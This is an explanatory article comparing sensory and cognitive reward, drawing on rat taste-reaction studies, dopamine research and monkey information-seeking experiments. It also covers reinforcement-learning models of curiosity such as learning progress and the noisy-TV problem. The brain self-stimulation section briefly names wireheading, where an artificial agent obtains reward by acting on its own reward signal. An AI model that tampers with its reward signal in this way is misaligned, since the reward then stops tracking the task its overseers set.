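# Sensory and Cognitive Reward as Separate Motivational Systems, in Animals and in Artificial Agents

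## What sensory and cognitive reward mean

In the study of behaviour, reward is a signal that makes the act before it more likely to happen again. Much of what animals work for is sensory reward, which comes from the effect of a stimulus on the body or the senses. Writers also call it hedonic reward when they mean the pleasure itself. For example, a thirsty walker buys a sweet drink, enjoys the taste, feels the thirst ease, and stops at the same kiosk the next day. Cognitive reward comes from a change in what an animal or a machine knows or can do. Someone who finishes a crossword gains no food, warmth or money, but may still buy the next day's paper to do another. News, novelty and the experience of getting better at something can also be cognitive rewards.

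Other animals also work for cognitive rewards. Around 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow found that monkeys solve mechanical puzzles without being offered food. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) cites this as a clear case of curiosity. Harlow explained the behaviour by a drive to manipulate things, similar to hunger. The roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, recount Robert White's 1959 objection that hunger comes from a deficit in the body and ends when the animal has eaten, whereas exploration does not come from such a deficit. George Loewenstein later revived the comparison, arguing that a gap in knowledge works like a deprivation, so a little information increases curiosity and enough information satisfies it. White and Loewenstein may both be right, because an answer ends curiosity about a particular question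 but not the general tendency to ask questions.

### Why the boundary is disputed

Music, play and beauty seem to offer both sensory and cognitive reward. A song has a timbre that acts on the ear, and it also sets up expectations that later bars meet or break. *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* (Kaplan and Oudeyer) describes an infant who bangs a toy car on the floor for the sound and after a while loses interest. Banging the car gives the infant a sensation and also teaches it something about cars and floors. *Motivated Cognition* (Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2017) gives the example of an amateur painter who may enjoy both looking at the canvas and mastering a difficulty, while also hoping to impress her husband and sell the picture.

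Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain separates sensory from cognitive reward at all. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, use "hedonic" for cognitive, aesthetic and moral pleasures as well as sensory ones. They review imaging studies in which food, sex, drugs, music and art produce very similar patterns of brain activity, and they favour a common currency for pleasure. They also caution that brain scans can miss small or fast differences between neighbouring groups of neurons, and that a region may be active because the person is judging or remembering a pleasure that arises elsewhere. The overlap is therefore good evidence that different pleasures share brain mechanisms, but weaker evidence that they share a cause.

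The psychologist Daniel Berlyne offered a way to distinguish sensory from cognitive reward by cause. In the 1960s, he observed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity all depend on a comparison, either between parts of what someone perceives now or between the present and what the person remembers or expects. He called such properties collative. Sweetness needs no such comparison. By Berlyne's test, a song supplies both rewards, and a rough way to estimate the share of each is to remove everything that remains to learn and see how much of the appeal survives. A sweet drink keeps most of its appeal on the hundredth day, while a crossword solved yesterday keeps almost none. The test is inconclusive for familiar songs, which people replay for years, because a correct prediction might itself be rewarding. Oudeyer and Kaplan include a motive to seek familiar, predictable situations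 in their catalogue, and they class it with curiosity because it also depends on comparing a prediction with an observation.

### Three divisions that writers confuse

Sensory and cognitive reward differ in where the reward comes from. "Extrinsic" and "intrinsic" mark a different distinction, and both words are used in more than one way. For the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, people are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for some separate outcome. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against reading "intrinsic" as "internal", and give the example of a child doing homework. If she works to escape punishment by her parents, her motive is external and extrinsic. If she works because she wants a certain job one day, her motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. She is intrinsically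 motivated only if she works because she enjoys the problems. *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas*, a paper on artificial agents with simulated emotions, makes this mistake when it starts from the psychologists' definition and then equates extrinsic with external reward and intrinsic with internal reward.

In machine learning, extrinsic reward is supplied by the task, and intrinsic reward is computed by the agent from its own state. Either kind can be sensory or cognitive. A robot that computes a reward from its battery charge has an intrinsic reward, although charge is the nearest thing a robot has to food. A designer who scores a robot on how many rooms it has mapped gives it an extrinsic reward for gaining knowledge. Oudeyer and Kaplan, who follow Berlyne, would not call the battery reward intrinsic, because it depends on what the sensor measures; for them, the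 search for food is the typical non-intrinsic motive. Under Ryan and Deci's wording, someone who sips wine for the taste is intrinsically motivated. People can therefore agree on the facts of a case and disagree about the label. The machine-learning sense is the safest of the three because it depends only on whether the task or the agent supplies the reward.

Observers also struggle to tell why an animal seeks information, because they can't ask it. Kidd and Hayden imagine a monkey that performs a colour task for the chance to look around its surroundings. The monkey may be curious, or it may be acting as though the view could hold something useful.

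"Wanting" and "liking" form a third pair. Berridge and Kringelbach divide the response to any reward into liking (the reaction to the pleasure), wanting (the motivation to get the thing) and learning. Liking and wanting can be separated in rats, whose facial reactions to sweetness survive the loss of dopamine. But liking doesn't belong only to the senses, or wanting only to the mind. A sweet drink involves both, and a detective story plausibly does too, since readers can be desperate to know the ending and then be disappointed by it.

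### Reinforcement learning in four formulas

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. The word "reward" has a slightly different meaning here than in neuropsychology, where, as Kaplan and Oudeyer point out, it is usually an object or event that the animal seeks out again. In reinforcement learning, it is a number that the agent learns to accumulate, and a programmer can compute that number from the agent's own learning.

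Where an agent has both kinds of reward, designers commonly add them:

r(t) = e(t) + β i(t)

Here e(t) is the extrinsic reward at time t, i(t) is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight given to the intrinsic reward. Whatever learns from r(t) receives only their total, not the separate values.

An agent that looked only one step ahead would never cross a room for a drink, so it learns to maximise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

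G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a drink worth 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

The agent cannot see its future rewards, so it learns to predict them. A value estimate is the return it expects from a given state s:

V(s) = E[ G(t) | the state at time t is s ]

Agents often keep such an estimate for each action in each state, and then pick the action with the highest one.

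The reward prediction error is the gap between what the agent expected and what it got, counting the prospects of the new state s′ as part of what it got:

δ(t) = r(t+1) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose an agent moves from a state with an estimated value of 0.5 to one with an estimated value of 0.9 and receives no reward on that step. If γ is 0.9, the error δ is 0 + 0.81 − 0.5 = +0.31, and the agent raises its estimate of the earlier state by some fraction of that. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that the neurons fire for unpredicted rewards, much as δ is positive when a reward is unpredicted. Dopamine neurons also respond to some novel stimuli that have never come with a reward, which is one reason to ask whether the brain treats novelty itself as a reward.

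### Novelty, prediction error, information gain and learning progress

Four quantities recur as candidates for cognitive reward, and an example can illustrate them. An agent can listen to any of three channels. At every moment, each channel has either a sound or a silence, and the agent guesses which comes next. The first channel carries a steady tone. The second carries random static, which is equally likely to be on or off at each moment. The third carries a repeating rhythm that is on half the time and that the agent can learn with practice. The agent has already heard all three often enough to know how common sound is on each, and it then practises for two blocks.

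Novelty is how rarely the agent has observed something. A simple measure is 1 − P(x), where P(x) is the share of past observations that were x.

Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and the observed event, here the share of wrong guesses in a block. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues) distinguishes it from novelty using two sequences, each three-quarters A and one-quarter B. In a random sequence, B is both rarer and less expected than A. In the repeating sequence AAABAAAB, B is just as rare, but a listener who has learned the pattern expects it each time. Prediction error also differs from reward prediction error, because static that never brings a reward produces many wrong guesses about what comes next but no disappointment about reward.

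Information gain is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Oudeyer and Kaplan measure it as the fall in uncertainty, H(before) − H(after), where H = −Σ p log p over the possible events. This measure is negative when an observation weakens a confident but mistaken belief, because the agent's uncertainty rises even though its beliefs have changed a great deal. Other measures use the distance between the old and new beliefs, which is never negative.

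Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's predictions or performance improve, for example the mean error in an earlier block minus the mean error in a later one. When measuring performance, the error is how far the agent misses a goal it has set itself. The two versions can differ, since a basketball player may correctly predict that the ball will miss the hoop.

| | Steady tone | Random static | Learnable pattern |
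|---|---|---|---|
| Average novelty of a moment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction error, block 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Prediction error, block 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Information gain between blocks (bits per guess) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, its uncertainty about the next moment of the pattern falls from 0.97 bits to 0.72, which gives the figure of 0.25 bits. Its uncertainty about the static stays at 1 bit.

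An agent rewarded for prediction error will settle on the static. It gets 0.5 from the static in every block, but its reward from the pattern shrinks as it learns, so learning drives it towards the noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows endless unpredictable pictures. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments in which seeking novelty distracted people in a similar way. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets nothing from the static and 0.2 from the pattern. Once it has mastered the pattern, that reward also falls to zero, and the agent can move on to something else.

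Learning progress also has weaknesses. If the agent compares its latest errors with its earlier ones, regardless of what it was listening to, a switch from static to tone counts as progress of 0.5, more than the pattern ever gives. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a robot that turns from watching a leaf in the wind to staring at a white wall. Progress is also hard to measure in small samples. With only 20 guesses in a block, chance alone makes the error on the static differ between blocks by about 0.16 (one standard deviation), nearly as much as the real progress on the pattern. Only longer blocks reduce this variation, but they make the agent slower to notice where it is learning.

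### Where learning-progress reward came from

In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error. He reasoned that the agent's model would improve where it made errors, so the errors and the reward would shrink and the agent would move on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains why this fails in a world with randomness and proposes rewarding improvement instead. The system has a world model, which predicts the next input, and a confidence module, which learns to estimate the world model's expected error in each situation. Both adjust after every observation, and the curiosity reward is the change in expected error. A controller uses Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions, to learn to seek out situations where such changes are likely.

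He tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random. The world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Random exploration is a weak baseline, and the comparison left out the older prediction-error reward, so the case for the correction rested more on the argument than on the experiment. The system also added its curiosity reward to any external reward. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005), a later history of the idea, still used a plain sum as its example of how to combine the two rewards.

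Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, applied the idea to robots with a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. A robot never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to decide which situations are similar enough to compare. Categories that are too broad lead it into the trap of the leaf and the wall, while a quick learner exhausts overly narrow ones almost at once. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a robot that squashes a toy on the floor a few times and never tries the sofa. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity starts with one large region of situations and actions, splits it step by step into more uniform regions, and tracks the errors in each. The robot mostly chooses the action whose region has recently shown the most progress, though in the experiments it typically acted at random about a third of the time.

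Kaplan and Oudeyer later proposed that children do something similar. They imagine a learner with four activities to choose from. It ignores the one it can already predict and the one it cannot learn. It starts with the activity in which its errors fall fastest, then turns to the one in which they fall more slowly when progress levels off. Development therefore follows an orderly sequence without a preset timetable. At the time, the support for this hypothesis about children came from experiments with robots; experiments in which people choose what to learn came later.

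### Three questions

Whether sensory and cognitive reward form one system or two is too coarse a question, because two rewards can merge at different points on the way from stimulus to action. Modirshanechi and colleagues contrast a design that adds the rewards at the start and learns from the total with one that learns from each reward in parallel and combines the results only to select an action. Their contrast yields three questions that apply to an animal as well as to a program:

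1. Are the sources separate? Each reward may arise from a signal of its own, or one signal may carry both.
2. Are the value estimates separate? The animal or agent may learn to predict future sensory reward and future cognitive reward apart, or it may predict only their total.
3. Do the two stay separate until the choice? Each may favour its own action right up to that point, or some earlier stage may already have merged them into one value for each action.

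Two systems can be separate in one of these ways but not in the others. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent had separate reward sources but a single value estimate. An agent could also learn two value estimates from separate sources, then add them together for each action before comparing the actions. One burst of dopamine could feed two learners, producing separate values from a shared source. An animal may turn towards a sudden noise through a fixed reaction that needs no learned value, in which case turning and drinking would compete for the same muscles without a pair of value estimates.

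Choices alone are often not enough to distinguish these arrangements. People will pay more for the answers to trivia questions that make them more curious, and Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that people can compare money and information on a common scale. But people could make this comparison when choosing even if the two rewards have separate sources and separate value estimates. Mathematically, as long as behaviour stays fixed and both rewards have the same discount factor, the value of the summed reward equals the sum of the separate values, so both arrangements give every action the same value.

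An animal that stores sensory and cognitive reward separately behaves differently from one that stores only their sum when the weights on the two rewards change. Suppose a drinking spout is worth 1.0 in expected future sweetness and a window is worth 0.8 in expected future information. A thirsty animal goes to the spout. Once it has drunk its fill, sweetness counts for only a quarter as much. If the animal stores the two values separately, the spout's value drops to 0.25 and the animal goes to the window at once. If it stores only the totals, it can't tell how much of the 1.0 came from sweetness, so it keeps returning to the spout until enough dull sips have lowered the estimate. Modirshanechi and colleagues take this kind of quick switching in people, together with partly distinct neural responses to information and to reward, as evidence against the single sum. They grant, however, that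 the sum accounts well for how dopamine neurons respond to reward and novelty together.

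## Taste pleasure and desire in rats

The reward from sweetness has at least two parts, liking and wanting, which the example of the spout and the window treats as one. In experiments on rats and mice since the late 1980s, drugs and brain damage have changed one without the other. News or novelty might therefore share one part with sugar and lack the other.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues had assumed liking and wanting always went together. Like most of their field, they accepted Roy Wise's hypothesis that dopamine turns the taste of food into pleasure. They changed their minds after observing rats' facial expressions.

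### Measuring liking from facial reactions

How much a rat eats depends on how much it wants the food as well as how much it enjoys it. To measure liking alone, researchers run liquid into the rat's mouth through a thin tube and film its reactions, so the rat does not have to approach anything or choose to drink. Sugar makes it stick out its tongue rhythmically, and very pleasant tastes add sideways tongue movements and long bouts of paw licking. Bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head and flail its forelimbs. Human infants and other primates share many of these reactions. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) used a version of this test, infusing one millilitre of weak sugar solution over a minute. They scored the film frame by frame and grouped movements into bins so that common ones did not outweigh rare ones.

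These reactions can't prove that an animal consciously feels pleasure, because they may be reflexes. Toronchuk and Ellis (2013) note in *Affective Neuronal Selection* that the reactions persist in decerebrate rats, whose brainstems work without the forebrain, and in infants born without most of the forebrain. But the reactions also depend on what the animal has learned and what its body needs. A rat that has learned to associate a sweet taste with illness shows disgust reactions to it, and a salt-deprived rat shows pleasure reactions to salt that used to cause disgust reactions. The test therefore measures how good a taste is to the animal at that moment, which is enough to test Wise's hypothesis.

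### Too little dopamine and too much

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in two forebrain regions of rats, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them. Their facial reactions to sugar and quinine were still normal. If dopamine produced pleasure, sugar should have lost its effect on their faces. The rats also learned to dislike a taste through aversion training, and diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats, still increased their positive reactions. Berridge and Robinson concluded that these rats had lost wanting but kept liking and the ability to learn new likes and dislikes.

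A finding of no change is convincing only if the test can detect a loss, and this test can. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a different brain region, blunted rats' positive reactions to sugar at every concentration, with nine animals in each group. Another laboratory reached a similar conclusion about dopamine using mice genetically engineered to be unable to make it. In *Reward without Dopamine* (Cannon and Palmiter, 2003), these mice still preferred sugar. Yet such mice starve to death even when highly palatable food is available, according to *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*.

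Extra dopamine increases wanting but has no detectable effect on liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their neurons by 70%. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner than normal mice, paused less, ignored more distractions and needed fewer trials to learn the task. But they showed no more pleasure than normal mice when they tasted sugar.

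Other measures of pleasure give different results. Rats lick in bursts, which get shorter when an experimenter dilutes the sugar. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as though the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that a licking rat has to keep choosing to drink, so the measure mixes wanting with liking. This is a good reason to trust the mouth infusions more. But if researchers attribute every conflicting result to wanting, the theory becomes hard to disprove, and the evidence for it comes largely from one test.

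A second dispute is about what dopamine does if it does not produce pleasure. *Putting desire on a budget* reviews experiments by John Salamone and colleagues in which changing dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred when they could get both without effort. When they had to work for the better food, animals with more dopamine worked harder. Dopamine may therefore affect how much effort an animal will make, rather than how attractive it finds a particular reward. The behavior of the mice in the runway fits either account, since a mouse that cares less about effort would also run faster.

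### Small sites that amplify liking

Some brain chemicals do increase liking, but only in a few small areas called hedonic hotspots. These include parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, and Berridge (2009), in *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards*, puts their size at about a cubic millimetre. There are others in the cortex and the brainstem. The best-studied way to increase liking in these hotspots is to stimulate opioid receptors, on which morphine also acts. Moccia, Mazza and colleagues (2018), in *The Experience of Pleasure*, report that opioid stimulation elsewhere in the brain's limbic structures increases appetite without increasing liking.

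Murata and Berridge reported in March 2026 that the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smell, is another site where drugs can amplify taste pleasure. In 13 rats with injections near the midline, an opioid drug raised positive reactions to sugar to 173% of their level after an inactive injection. Two other drugs, which act on different receptors, raised them to 183% and 198%. None of the drugs produced the reactions before the sugar arrived, so they amplified the pleasure of the taste rather than creating pleasure on their own.

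In 12 other rats, the researchers injected the same opioid drug a millimetre or two further to the side, and positive reactions fell to 61%. The evidence for this fall is weaker because an overall comparison of the drugs at that site showed no reliable difference.

Murata and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity, to see whether stimulating one hotspot activates the others. Fos rose in two known hotspots after the opioid injection, but neither increase remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 22 regions. The only increase that remained significant was in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons. Liking and wanting may therefore usually rise together, even though experimenters can separate them.

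### The salt experiment

In the spout example, an animal that had drunk its fill could switch to the window by giving less weight to a value it had already learned. Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson, who co-wrote the 1998 paper) and Berridge gave rats a harder problem in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’* (2013). They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever, together with a sound, predicted a squirt into the mouth of a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

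The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, which rules out a general increase in activity. Once their sodium had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt since the day of the test.

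A stored value estimate can't explain the rat's first approach to the lever. Suppose that training has given the salt lever a value of −1. That value changes only when the rat experiences a reward prediction error, and none has occurred when the lever first reappears, so the value is still −1. If the lever then retracts without any salt being delivered, the error is 0 − (−1) = +1, which moves the estimate towards zero. More trials without salt could teach the rat that the lever is harmless but could never make it attractive. The lever's value could become positive only after the rat tasted the salt and found it good.

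Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the saltiness itself and worked out its worth afresh when they saw the lever. To describe this, they use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

current value of the cue = (r + log κ) + γ V(s′)

Here r is the learned reward, κ reflects the animal's present state, and the last term is the discounted value of what follows. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose r is −1 and nothing of value follows. If deprivation raises κ to 7.4, log κ is about 2 and the cue's value rises from −1 to about +1.

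The equation describes the reversal but does not fully explain it. If κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would go from 0 to +2, but the rats ignored that lever. The change in κ has to apply only to salt, so the rat must remember which lever predicts salt. It could store how much saltiness each lever predicts, with its bodily needs determining whether saltiness adds to or subtracts from the lever's value. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes a related approach, with a learning agent that computes reward from bodily need.

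The salt experiment separates both wanting and liking from the value the rats had learned, but it does not separate wanting from liking. Over 80% of the rats showed positive taste reactions to the lever itself before any salt arrived, and they later reacted to the salt with pleasure too. Stored values still seem to govern some behaviour. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats had to taste salt in their new state before they would repeat actions that had earned it. A visible cue may allow an immediate revaluation that the memory of a rewarded action does not.

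The role of dopamine here is also uncertain. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found the largest rise in Fos in the nucleus accumbens when salt deprivation and the lever were combined. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in that region left salt appetite intact. The results are compatible because the second study measured appetite for salt rather than attraction to a cue. Still, a rise in Fos can't show that the attraction depends on dopamine.

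### Brain self-stimulation

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats will work for electric current delivered through a wire into certain parts of the brain. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (Runyon, Bui and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that connects the hindbrain, midbrain and forebrain. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press a lever for food for only an hour a day and gave them a second lever that delivered current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for current during that hour and ate too little to stay alive.

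Food and electrical current to the brain are separate sources of reward, but the rat has only one hour for both and can spend all of it on one. Food becomes less attractive as an animal fills up, but a pulse of current leaves the rat as hungry as before, so it has no such reason to stop. Wireheading, in which an artificial agent obtains reward by acting on its own reward signal, is named after wires like those that carry the current.

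Researchers still disagree about whether the stimulation is pleasant. A rat's lever presses show that it seeks more stimulation, but not that it enjoys it. According to Moccia and colleagues, scientists once regarded the brain's "reward system" as the source of all pleasure. Berridge now attributes desire to it, while the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp saw it as a drive to search and explore, which he called SEEKING. Toronchuk and Ellis describe SEEKING as serving every kind of goal, from food to a new job. If Panksepp was right, sensory and cognitive rewards could share one system for wanting even if their pleasures arise separately.

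In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus. The stimulation did not increase the rats' positive reactions to tastes, and if anything it made them show more disgust. So the rats ate more without liking the food more. However, this test shows only whether the stimulation makes a taste more pleasant, and the stimulation itself could still feel pleasant. Moccia and colleagues cite researchers who think dopamine release brings a pleasant state of appetite, in which pursuing food feels good whatever the food is like.

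Addiction gives some support to Berridge's view. Repeated use of some drugs makes the dopamine system more reactive. Terry Robinson and Berridge argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that if dopamine caused pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and be able to take less, which is not what happens. This counts against dopamine as the source of a drug's pleasure, but it leaves open whether craving can itself be pleasant.

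### Liking, wanting and the reward of a learning agent

The reward in reinforcement learning resembles liking because it arrives with the outcome. But an agent that still receives its reward and learns from it will normally keep pursuing it, whereas the rats without dopamine did nothing to get food, even though they still liked sugar and could still learn new dislikes. Wanting is closer to the value estimate, since both guide behaviour before the outcome arrives. But an ordinary value estimate changes only through learning, and the salt-deprived rats wanted the lever before they had learned anything new about it.

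Berridge and Aldridge describe the difference using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Predicted utility is how good someone expects an outcome to be, decision utility is how strongly it attracts them when they choose, and experienced utility is how good it turns out to be. They treat wanting as a form of decision utility. A standard agent picks the action with the highest predicted value, so its predicted and decision utilities are the same number. An agent that behaved like the salt-deprived rats would have to store what each outcome is like as well as how rewarding it has been, and value each outcome according to its present needs when it chooses.

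## Monkeys that pay for information and seek new pictures

The rats in the salt experiment pursued something they could taste. Monkeys also try to find out how much juice is coming, even when knowing won't change the amount, and to see pictures they have never seen before. Psychologists call the information about juice non-instrumental because the animal can't use it to get a better outcome. In recordings, monkeys' brains seem to process these two cognitive rewards differently. The value of information about juice ends up in the same signal as the value of the juice, while the search for new pictures seems to run through a separate circuit. Overlapping groups of researchers made both findings with similar methods, so the difference probably comes from what the monkeys were doing.

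### Choosing to know early

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two monkeys choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey got a big or a small drink of water, and both sizes were equally likely whichever colour it had chosen. One colour brought up a symbol whose shape showed which drink was coming, while the other brought up a symbol unrelated to the size of the drink. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

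A monkey that knows how much water is coming might enjoy it more, for example by tensing its cheeks in time to swish it around. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which a later symbol always showed the size of the drink before it arrived. The monkeys could now choose only whether to learn the size at once or after a delay, and they still preferred to learn it at once. Other species also give up reward for such information. *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023) reports that mice, choosing between options signalled by odours, would sacrifice water to learn about a reward they could not influence.

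Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 neurons that they presumed to release dopamine. On trials with only one target, the neurons tended to fire more if it was the informative target and less if it was the uninformative one. An agent that learned only about water would show no such difference. Suppose the big drink is worth 1 and the small one 0.2. Both targets lead to 0.6 on average after the same wait, so the agent would value them equally. Now suppose that seeing an informative symbol is itself worth 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the informative target is then worth 0.7 and the other 0.6. A monkey that expects either target with equal probability starts from 0.65, so the informative target produces a reward prediction error of +0.05 and the other an error of −0.05, which matches the pattern of the neurons' responses.

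The same neurons signalled water in the usual way. In the monkey whose preference varied from day to day, they also distinguished the two targets more sharply on days when it chose information more often (correlation 0.44). The signals for information and water had therefore merged by the time these neurons responded, but they could still have come from separate sources. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggested that specialised areas might supply the information signal.

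One candidate was the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that many neuroscientists thought computed the overall value of an option. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys gave up water to learn the result of a gamble early. Their choices combined the value of water and information. If the region coded this total value, neurons that fired more for water would usually fire more for information too. Instead, the effect of water on a neuron's firing was unrelated to the effect of information, an arrangement known as orthogonal coding. A later stage that receives signals from many such neurons could recover the two quantities separately or add them up with any weights.

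*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) reports a similar finding in monkeys that were shown the attributes of an option as separate cues. Neurons encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other attributes. But Perkins and Rich accept that other experiments have found integrated values in this region, so orthogonal coding may depend on the task.

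### What people and monkeys pay

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, gave people and monkeys nearly the same task. The 565 people worked online, and each chose between two offers 150 times. Each offer showed four stacks of virtual coins worth one cent per coin. The computer picked one stack at random from the chosen offer and added it to the person's winnings. The offer's colour showed whether the person would find out which stack had been picked or see only the message "You won ? coins!" The instructions made clear that finding out did not affect the payment.

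The researchers measured the price of information by how much worse an informative offer could be before people stopped preferring it. If someone is equally likely to choose an informative offer averaging five coins and an uninformative one averaging six, the information is worth one coin to that person. The average price was 1.00 cent, or 17% of the mean expected reward. Four monkeys saw bars instead of coins, chose with their eyes and received juice as the reward. Information affected the choices of all four, and one, animal R, gave up 0.048 ml of juice for it, or 16% of its mean expected reward.

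People paid 1.06 cents when the outcome was uncertain, but they also paid 0.72 cents when all four stacks were the same height and there was nothing to find out. About two-thirds of what they paid therefore had nothing to do with resolving uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their account, which the monkeys did not need because the juice arrived in their mouths. Some people might also have thought that the colour showed how many coins they would win, but the effect of uncertainty came mainly from participants who correctly reported what the colour meant. The effect was clear in the group but statistically significant in only 14% of individuals, whereas all four monkeys showed it.

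The value placed on information also depended on the type of uncertainty. For example, two offers could both have a mean of six coins, but one had two stacks of two coins and two stacks of ten, while the other had one stack of two, two stacks of six and one stack of ten.

| Offer | Uncertainty in bits | Standard deviation in coins | Range in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 6, 6, 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 8 |
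| 2, 2, 10, 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

An agent rewarded for information gain, measured as the reduction in uncertainty in bits, would give up the most reward to learn the result of the second offer. People and monkeys valued information about the third offer more, and the standard deviation fitted their choices better than either of the other measures. How much they paid for information depended on how much money or juice was at stake. An agent rewarded for learning progress would have no reason to give up any reward for the information, since the result of one random draw doesn't help it predict the next.

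A taste for gambling can't explain the willingness to give up reward for information either. Most people in the experiment avoided risk, whereas the monkeys mostly sought it, yet both gave up more for information when the outcome was more uncertain. When the researchers added a clock to the monkeys' offers, three monkeys also valued information more if it came long before the final reveal. In a separate test, 210 people on average preferred learning the result at once to learning it about 12 seconds later.

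### From separate signals to one value

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues looked for a signal of each offer's total value in the lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily old structure that strongly influences dopamine neurons. Habenula neurons fire more when things turn out worse than expected, so their signal is roughly the negative of the dopamine signal. The team recorded from 375 habenula neurons and 294 neurons in the pallidum, a region that sends signals to the habenula, while two monkeys did the task.

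To test whether a neuron carried total value, the researchers described its firing in two ways. The first gave a separate weight to each feature of an offer, such as its expected juice, its uncertainty, whether it was informative and when the information would come. The second used only the offer's total value to that monkey, as inferred from its choices. The researchers then calculated an index by dividing the variation explained by the second description by the variation explained by the first. The index is 1 for a neuron that carries only total value and 0 for a neuron whose responses to the features are unrelated to total value. Among neurons that responded strongly to the offers, most in the habenula had a high index, many of them close to 1, while the index in the pallidum was spread fairly evenly.

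The habenula might add together signals like those of two neurons in the pallidum. One fired for informative offers, and more strongly when there was more uncertainty to resolve or when the information would come earlier, but it did not respond to the amount of juice. The other responded to how much juice to expect and how soon, but not to information. Consider a habenula neuron that receives both kinds of signal, weighted by the monkey's preferences. If animal R is offered 0.30 ml without information or 0.27 ml with it, the neuron's response to the second offer would match a value of 0.27 + 0.048 = 0.318 ml, adding 0.048 ml for the information. Habenula neurons fire less for better offers, so this one would fire less for the second offer, and the monkey would tend to choose it.

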